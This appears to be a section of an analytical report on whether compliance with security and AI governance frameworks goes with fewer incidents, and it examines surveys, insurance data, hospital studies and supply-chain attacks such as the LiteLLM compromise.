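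A mandatory audit goes further because companies cannot opt out, but its effect on supply-chain security would depend on what the auditor has to test. An audit that checks an AI developer's conduct against its own safety plan will cover hijacked packages only if the plan does. A law that applied only to the developers of the largest models would also leave out companies like LiteLLM, which supply the software around the models.

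## Whether compliance goes with fewer incidents

If certified companies reliably suffered fewer attacks, a buyer would not need to know how the auditor worked. The direct test is to compare incident rates at organisations that follow a framework with those at similar organisations that don't. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU AI Act. The nearest substitute is research on ordinary cybersecurity, in which academics and insurers have made such comparisons among hospitals, businesses and insurance customers.

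### AI frameworks and incident rates

The AI frameworks are too new for there to be much evidence on whether compliance goes with fewer incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 is three years old, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, summarises several studies of ISO/IEC 42001, but those studies concern organisational practices such as ethical governance and knowledge management.

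Incidents are also hard to count. According to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), the public databases of AI incidents are voluntary and use different definitions. Even a complete list would not give an incident rate, which also requires the number of organisations that ran AI systems without an incident.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, came closest to testing whether compliance goes with fewer incidents. They used automated text analysis to look for signs in 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database that the organisations had met provisions of the AI Act, NIST's framework and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires once a system is on the market. Organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the incidents. Of these,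 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the other 456.

That contrast largely results from the method. Mumtaz and colleagues used keywords and how the incident came to light to decide whether an organisation had monitored its system, so an incident that internal monitoring detected would nearly always count as evidence of monitoring. They acknowledge that the database probably misses incidents that organisations fix quietly, and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general.

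The study also has little bearing on supply-chain attacks. It excludes cases of malicious misuse, and it treats MANAGE 3 in NIST's framework, which is about third-party resources, as a provision about communication. Every organisation in the sample had an incident, so the results could not show whether compliance prevents incidents.

### Surveys of victims

IBM's annual survey of data breaches has the same limitation, and people quote it far more often. IBM (2025) announced that 13% of organisations had reported breaches of AI models or applications, and that 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls (limits on who can use or change an AI system). IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach of some kind. The 13% is therefore about 78 breached organisations, and does not measure how often companies that use AI suffer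 an AI breach.

The 97% of breached organisations that lacked proper access controls amounts to about 76 organisations. IBM did not survey organisations without a breach, so this figure can't show whether access controls helped. The controls might matter a great deal if only half of the organisations without a breach lacked them, but they would have made no visible difference if 97% did.

An article in Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?*, quotes both figures and then recommends SLSA, a specification for recording how a file was built. The 97% figure is about access controls, which do a different job, so it is not evidence for SLSA, though SLSA may well be a good idea.

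IBM (2026) covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* reports that 21% of them had a security incident involving an AI model or application, and that 92% of this group lacked proper AI access controls. Across the whole sample, 40% applied access controls to AI models and data. As a rough comparison, these figures imply that about 10 of the 126 organisations with an AI incident (8%) had proper access controls, while about 231 of the other 476 (49%) had some access controls.

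This looks like a large effect, but "proper" controls may be a stricter standard than having any controls, which would exaggerate the gap. An organisation that has just had an AI breach is also likely to describe its own controls as inadequate. The comparison group consists of organisations that had suffered other breaches, so it doesn't represent companies in general. Emerging Europe also reports that the sample is not statistical and that the researchers consider it biased towards organisations with mature security programmes.

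IBM also estimates how various factors affect the cost of a breach. In 2025, breaches cost about $147,000 less than average at organizations with AI governance policies and about $174,000 more than average at those that broke regulations. These differences are 3% to 4% of the $4.44 million average. They measure the cost of a breach, not the chance of having one, and fines may account for part of the extra cost of breaking regulations.

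Defenders of the payment-card standard sometimes make a similar argument, that investigators tend to find breached merchants were not compliant. The standard is so long that this would often be true of merchants without a breach too. Stevens and colleagues counted 851 controls in the version they audited. Suppose, for illustration, that a merchant has a 99.9% chance of meeting each control on any given day, and that the controls are independent. Its chance of meeting all 851 is 0.999 to the power of 851, or about 43%, so more than half of such merchants would fail an inspection. To support the argument, investigators would have to inspect merchants without a breach just as thoroughly.

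### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The most promising figures on certification come from Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that certifies organisations against five basic technical controls, including keeping software up to date and limiting access to accounts. At the basic level, organisations assess themselves and a certification body verifies the assessment. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing.

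The UK government often cites insurance data as evidence that its Cyber Essentials scheme works. In October 2024, a minister said in *cyber essentials 10 years on* that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and that the government "could now prove" that the scheme worked. A 2026 government press release also describes 92% fewer claims as "proving it works", and attributes the figure to "last year". Either the gap was the same again or the press release reused the old figure.

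An earlier version of the figure was 80%. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned from a research company, takes it from the National Cyber Security Centre's 2023 annual review. The review compared certified and uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy, using claims from 2022.

The evaluators' own work was mainly a survey of 606 organisations that held or had once held a certificate and 516 that never had. It mostly measured beliefs. For example, 82% of the certified group were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Confidence was similarly high among organisations that had never been certified, which DSIT attributes to overconfidence.

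The survey does provide good evidence that the two groups differ in ways unrelated to the certificate. Certified organisations rated their concern about cyber attacks at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for the others. They thought they would very likely have put the controls in place without the scheme. Of the organisations that had never held a certificate, 72% used no other security scheme or standard. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024 (just over 31,000 of more than 5 million).

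### How careful firms can create a gap

Suppose 10,000 firms hold the same insurance policy. Of these, 2,000 are careful, and 80% of the careful firms get a certificate. The other 8,000 are less careful, and only 1% of them get one. That makes 1,680 certified firms, nearly all of them careful, and 8,320 uncertified ones. The table shows two scenarios that would give an insurer almost identical data.

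| | The certificate does nothing | The certificate halves claims |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms that claim each year, without a certificate | 0.5% | 1% |
| Other firms that claim each year, without a certificate | 5% | 4% |
| Claims from the 1,680 certified firms | 12 (0.7%) | about 10 (0.6%) |
| Claims from the 8,320 uncertified firms | 398 (4.8%) | about 321 (3.9%) |
| Gap between the two groups | 85% fewer | 85% fewer |

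The insurer's headline figure would be 85% whether buying a certificate gave a firm no protection or halved its risk, so a firm can't tell from that figure alone whether a certificate would protect it.

If the certificate does nothing, selection can't make the gap between certified and uncertified firms larger than the gap between careful and careless ones. For selection alone to produce a gap of 92%, careless firms would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones. That is a very large difference, although firms also vary in size, industry and how attractive they are to criminals. Certified firms that got their insurance free with the certificate may also be less likely to remember it and make a claim. Cyber Essentials seems more likely than not to have some effect, but that effect could be far below 92%.

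In DSIT's survey, 35% of the certified organisations said they first got a certificate mainly because government contracts required one. Unusual care did not lead these organisations to certify, so an insurer could make a better comparison by setting their claims against those of similar firms that do not sell to the government.

The government also cites a laboratory-style finding that the five controls mitigate 99% of vulnerabilities exploitable from the internet. A 2019 study with the same lead author got a similar result by applying 200 randomly chosen vulnerabilities to four imaginary companies. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, object that real attackers don't choose at random, and that the 2019 study assumed firms install security updates promptly, which they often don't.

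### Compliance and breaches in US hospitals

US hospitals have to disclose data breaches, so researchers can compare breach records with survey data on hospital security. In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, Kwon and Johnson (2013) studied 243 hospitals using a statistical model that lets compliance and breaches affect each other. This is useful because a hospital may tighten its compliance after a breach or learn from one that it was not compliant.

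The result depended on how well the hospital already ran its security. In hospitals with mature security operations, breaches harmed compliance, but compliance did not affect actual security. Kroll's *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution* reports that among hospitals with the weakest security, complying with rules such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law, improved the protection of patient information. Kroll, a risk consultancy, helped produce the survey data. The main weakness is that the model used perceived compliance, which is the hospitals' own view of how well they complied.

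*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) used a larger sample, 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009. It applied a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the chance of a breach at any given time. Hospitals that invested in security before a breach later had lower failure rates, and investing early was more cost-effective than investing afterwards. But external pressure, such as regulation, reduced the benefit of investing early.

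They conclude that voluntary investments have more impact than involuntary ones. This is plausible, because a hospital that buys a system to satisfy a regulator may not use it well. The difference could also be another selection effect, if hospitals that invest voluntarily are better managed in other ways.

A third study, by Corey Angst and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame, found that hospitals using more security technology did not have fewer breaches, according to Security Magazine's *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018). The study covered 938 breaches and found that institutional factors mattered most, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Study* (2018). Hospitals with more security technology may also detect more of their breaches, which would hide some of its benefit. In *SoK*, a review of cyber risk research, Woods and Böhme warn that simple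 statistical comparisons in this field produce spurious results, in which more security can appear to go with more harm.

All of this research predates AI supply chains, and hospitals' breaches in those years often involved lost laptops or staff errors. The 2013 study's pattern, in which rules help most where there was little security to begin with, still seems believable for other organisations.

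### Individual controls

A certificate covers many controls, so it may be easier to test whether particular controls go with fewer incidents. Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven academic, that linked security controls to outcomes such as insurance claims or infected machines. They extracted 128 variables and looked for controls that ranked high in several studies. The two best were reducing the attack surface (switching off or closing whatever an attacker could reach) and installing security updates quickly.

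Much of the evidence comes from insurers and brokers, who know which customers made claims. The broker Marsh compared customers' answers to a questionnaire with their claims. Customers who said they hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to claim, and no other control exceeded a factor of 2.92. Coalition, a cyber insurer, found that customers running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to claim. In a survey of firms in Israel, Gandal and colleagues found that six basic measures together were associated with a drop in the share of firms reporting an attack from 80% to 42%.

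A control's effect can depend heavily on how an organisation uses it. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from an app, cut the risk of compromise by 99% in a study of Microsoft accounts, but it was the weakest of the 11 controls tested in Marsh's data on whole organisations. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations may apply it inconsistently, so attackers find the accounts without it. Marsh's customers may also face more skilled attackers.

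Overall, they conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one. This closely matches the third question of the sufficiency test, whether anyone checks the control in operation. If a questionnaire or yearly audit records "yes" for multi-factor authentication, an organisation that protects every account gets the same result as one that protects only its administrators.

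Woods and Seymour go further and argue that policies mandating specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. Their evidence doesn't quite support this, because they selected studies of controls, not of mandates. A mandate that also specified what the controls must cover, such as every account that can publish software, would avoid much of the problem they describe. They make a stronger case that government support for shared information, such as the US catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, helps firms install the right updates first.

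None of the studies was a randomised trial, and Marsh tested each control separately, so a careful firm's good record may be credited to every control it uses. Outside scanners can see a company's web servers but not its internal practices, so researchers have studied the visible controls most. Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, one of the insurers whose data they reviewed. Their results don't obviously favour it, though, since the best-performing controls are mostly routine work by a company's own staff.

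### How many firms a good study would need

Incidents are rare in any one year, so a small study can easily miss a real effect. Suppose, as an illustration, that 2% of firms without a certificate have a serious incident each year, and that certification cuts this to 1%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. These thresholds correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of firms needed in each group:

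(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The study would need about 2,300 certified firms and 2,300 uncertified firms, with about 23 incidents expected in the first group and 46 in the second. This calculation assumes that the groups differ only in certification. A larger sample would not correct for careful firms being more likely to certify.

Only 15% of breaches in IBM's 2025 sample began with a supplier or supply-chain compromise. Applying that share to the example lowers the yearly rates to 0.3% and 0.15%, so a study would need about 15,600 firms in each group. Only large insurers and governments are likely to have data on that many firms, and a study limited to AI supply chains would need even more.

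The formula also assumes that incidents at different firms are independent. This is a poor assumption for supply-chain attacks, because the March compromise of LiteLLM may have exposed about 2,500 organisations at once. A study in a year without such an attack might record almost no incidents in either group. If the study included the LiteLLM attack, its results would depend mainly on which firms installed LiteLLM that morning. The number of separate attacks, which is far smaller than the number of firms, may matter more.

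Slow discovery can also distort incident counts. According to IBM's 2025 report, supply-chain breaches take an average of 196 days to identify. If every breach took that long and breaches occurred evenly through the year, about 54% would still be undiscovered at the end of a one-year study, which would count the victims as firms without an incident. If certified firms discover breaches faster, they would appear to have more of them than uncertified firms with the same actual breach rate.

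### What compliance adds and what it displaces

Compliance can be useful even if nobody has measured its effect well. Many attacks exploit basic omissions, such as outdated software or unused accounts left open, and a framework forces an organisation to look for them. A small company may not list the components it runs until a customer asks for a compliance certificate, even though it would need that list to respond to an attack.

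A requirement also helps security staff argue for funding. In DSIT's survey, 86% of certified organisations said Cyber Essentials had directly strengthened senior managers' understanding of cyber risk, and 76% had taken preventive measures beyond those in the scheme. These are opinions from organisations that had paid for the certificate, but they are consistent with the improvement Kwon and Johnson found among the weakest hospitals.

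The case against compliance is that it takes staff time away from security work. Suppose the retailer has one security engineer, who spends six weeks a year gathering screenshots and updating policies for an auditor. In that time the engineer could have pinned the chatbot's dependencies and removed unused keys from its servers. In its report on hospitals, Kroll warned that they overemphasised a "checklist" mentality at the expense of more lasting changes. The anonymous Delve customer's account of knowingly adopting inaccurate policies is an extreme example.

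There is little direct evidence on how often compliance work displaces other security work. None of the studies above measured how security staff spent their time before and after certification, which would be a good test. Kwon and Johnson's result on external pressure is consistent with displaced effort, but also with other explanations. LiteLLM's new SOC 2 audit is unlikely to have distracted its staff from the leaked master key, because revoking a key takes minutes.

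Organisations with general security certificates may also lack basic controls. Of the 53 organisations in DSIT's survey that had ISO/IEC 27001 certificates but not Cyber Essentials, 42% (about 22) said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls, even though ISO/IEC 27001 certification is a much longer and more expensive process. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported.

The arguments for and against compliance therefore seem to apply to different organisations. A small firm with no inventory and no security staff probably gains from almost any reasonable framework. A company that already does the basics well gains less, and loses more if its engineers have to write compliance documents.

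### Attacks through trusted suppliers

The evidence above mostly concerns attackers who get in through an exposed server, a stolen password or a deceptive email. Cyber Essentials is explicitly meant to protect against common internet attacks, including those by people with limited technical skill. In a supply-chain attack, the victim's own installer brings in the harmful code. Some of the controls that do well in the insurance data would still help, but one of those controls can make matters worse.

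| Control | Link with ordinary incidents | Likely effect on a supply-chain attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening systems | Claims 5.58 times less likely (Marsh) | Limits what a malicious component can reach, but does not keep it out |
| Restricting privileged accounts | Claims 2.92 times less likely (Marsh) | Limits the damage, and could have protected LiteLLM's publishing token in March |
| Installing updates quickly | Second-best control (Woods and Seymour) | Fixes known flaws, but also installs a hijacked release sooner |
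| Monitoring computers and servers | Claims 2.23 times less likely (Marsh) | May reveal the theft after the code has run |
| Filtering email | Claims 1.56 times less likely (Marsh) | None, because the component does not arrive by email |
| Multi-factor authentication | Claims 1.44 times less likely (Marsh) | Protects maintainers' logins, but not stolen tokens that bypass it |

Marsh found fewer claims among organisations that fixed serious vulnerabilities within seven days. Waiting one day before updating would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases and still left six days to install fixes. A framework that required updates after a day but within a week would therefore cover both risks, while one that rewarded the fastest possible updating would discourage the wait.

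Supply-chain attacks also change whose compliance matters. In an ordinary breach, the outcome usually depends on the victim's own controls, so it makes sense to compare certified and uncertified victims. When an attacker takes over a supplier, the first failure is at the supplier, and a certified customer may install the bad component just as an uncertified one would. A useful study would also have to compare suppliers, for example by checking whether packages from certified companies are hijacked less often.

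DSIT's survey is the closest thing to evidence on this. About 15% of the certified organisations required their own suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials and planned to continue. Only 8% of certified organisations said they had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57% said it was too difficult to judge. On the day the evaluation came out, the minister said that organisations which require certificates from their suppliers "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". The survey only weakly supports that claim. Even if the minister is right, such a requirement covers only the suppliers an organisation pays, which excludes most of the retailer's packages.
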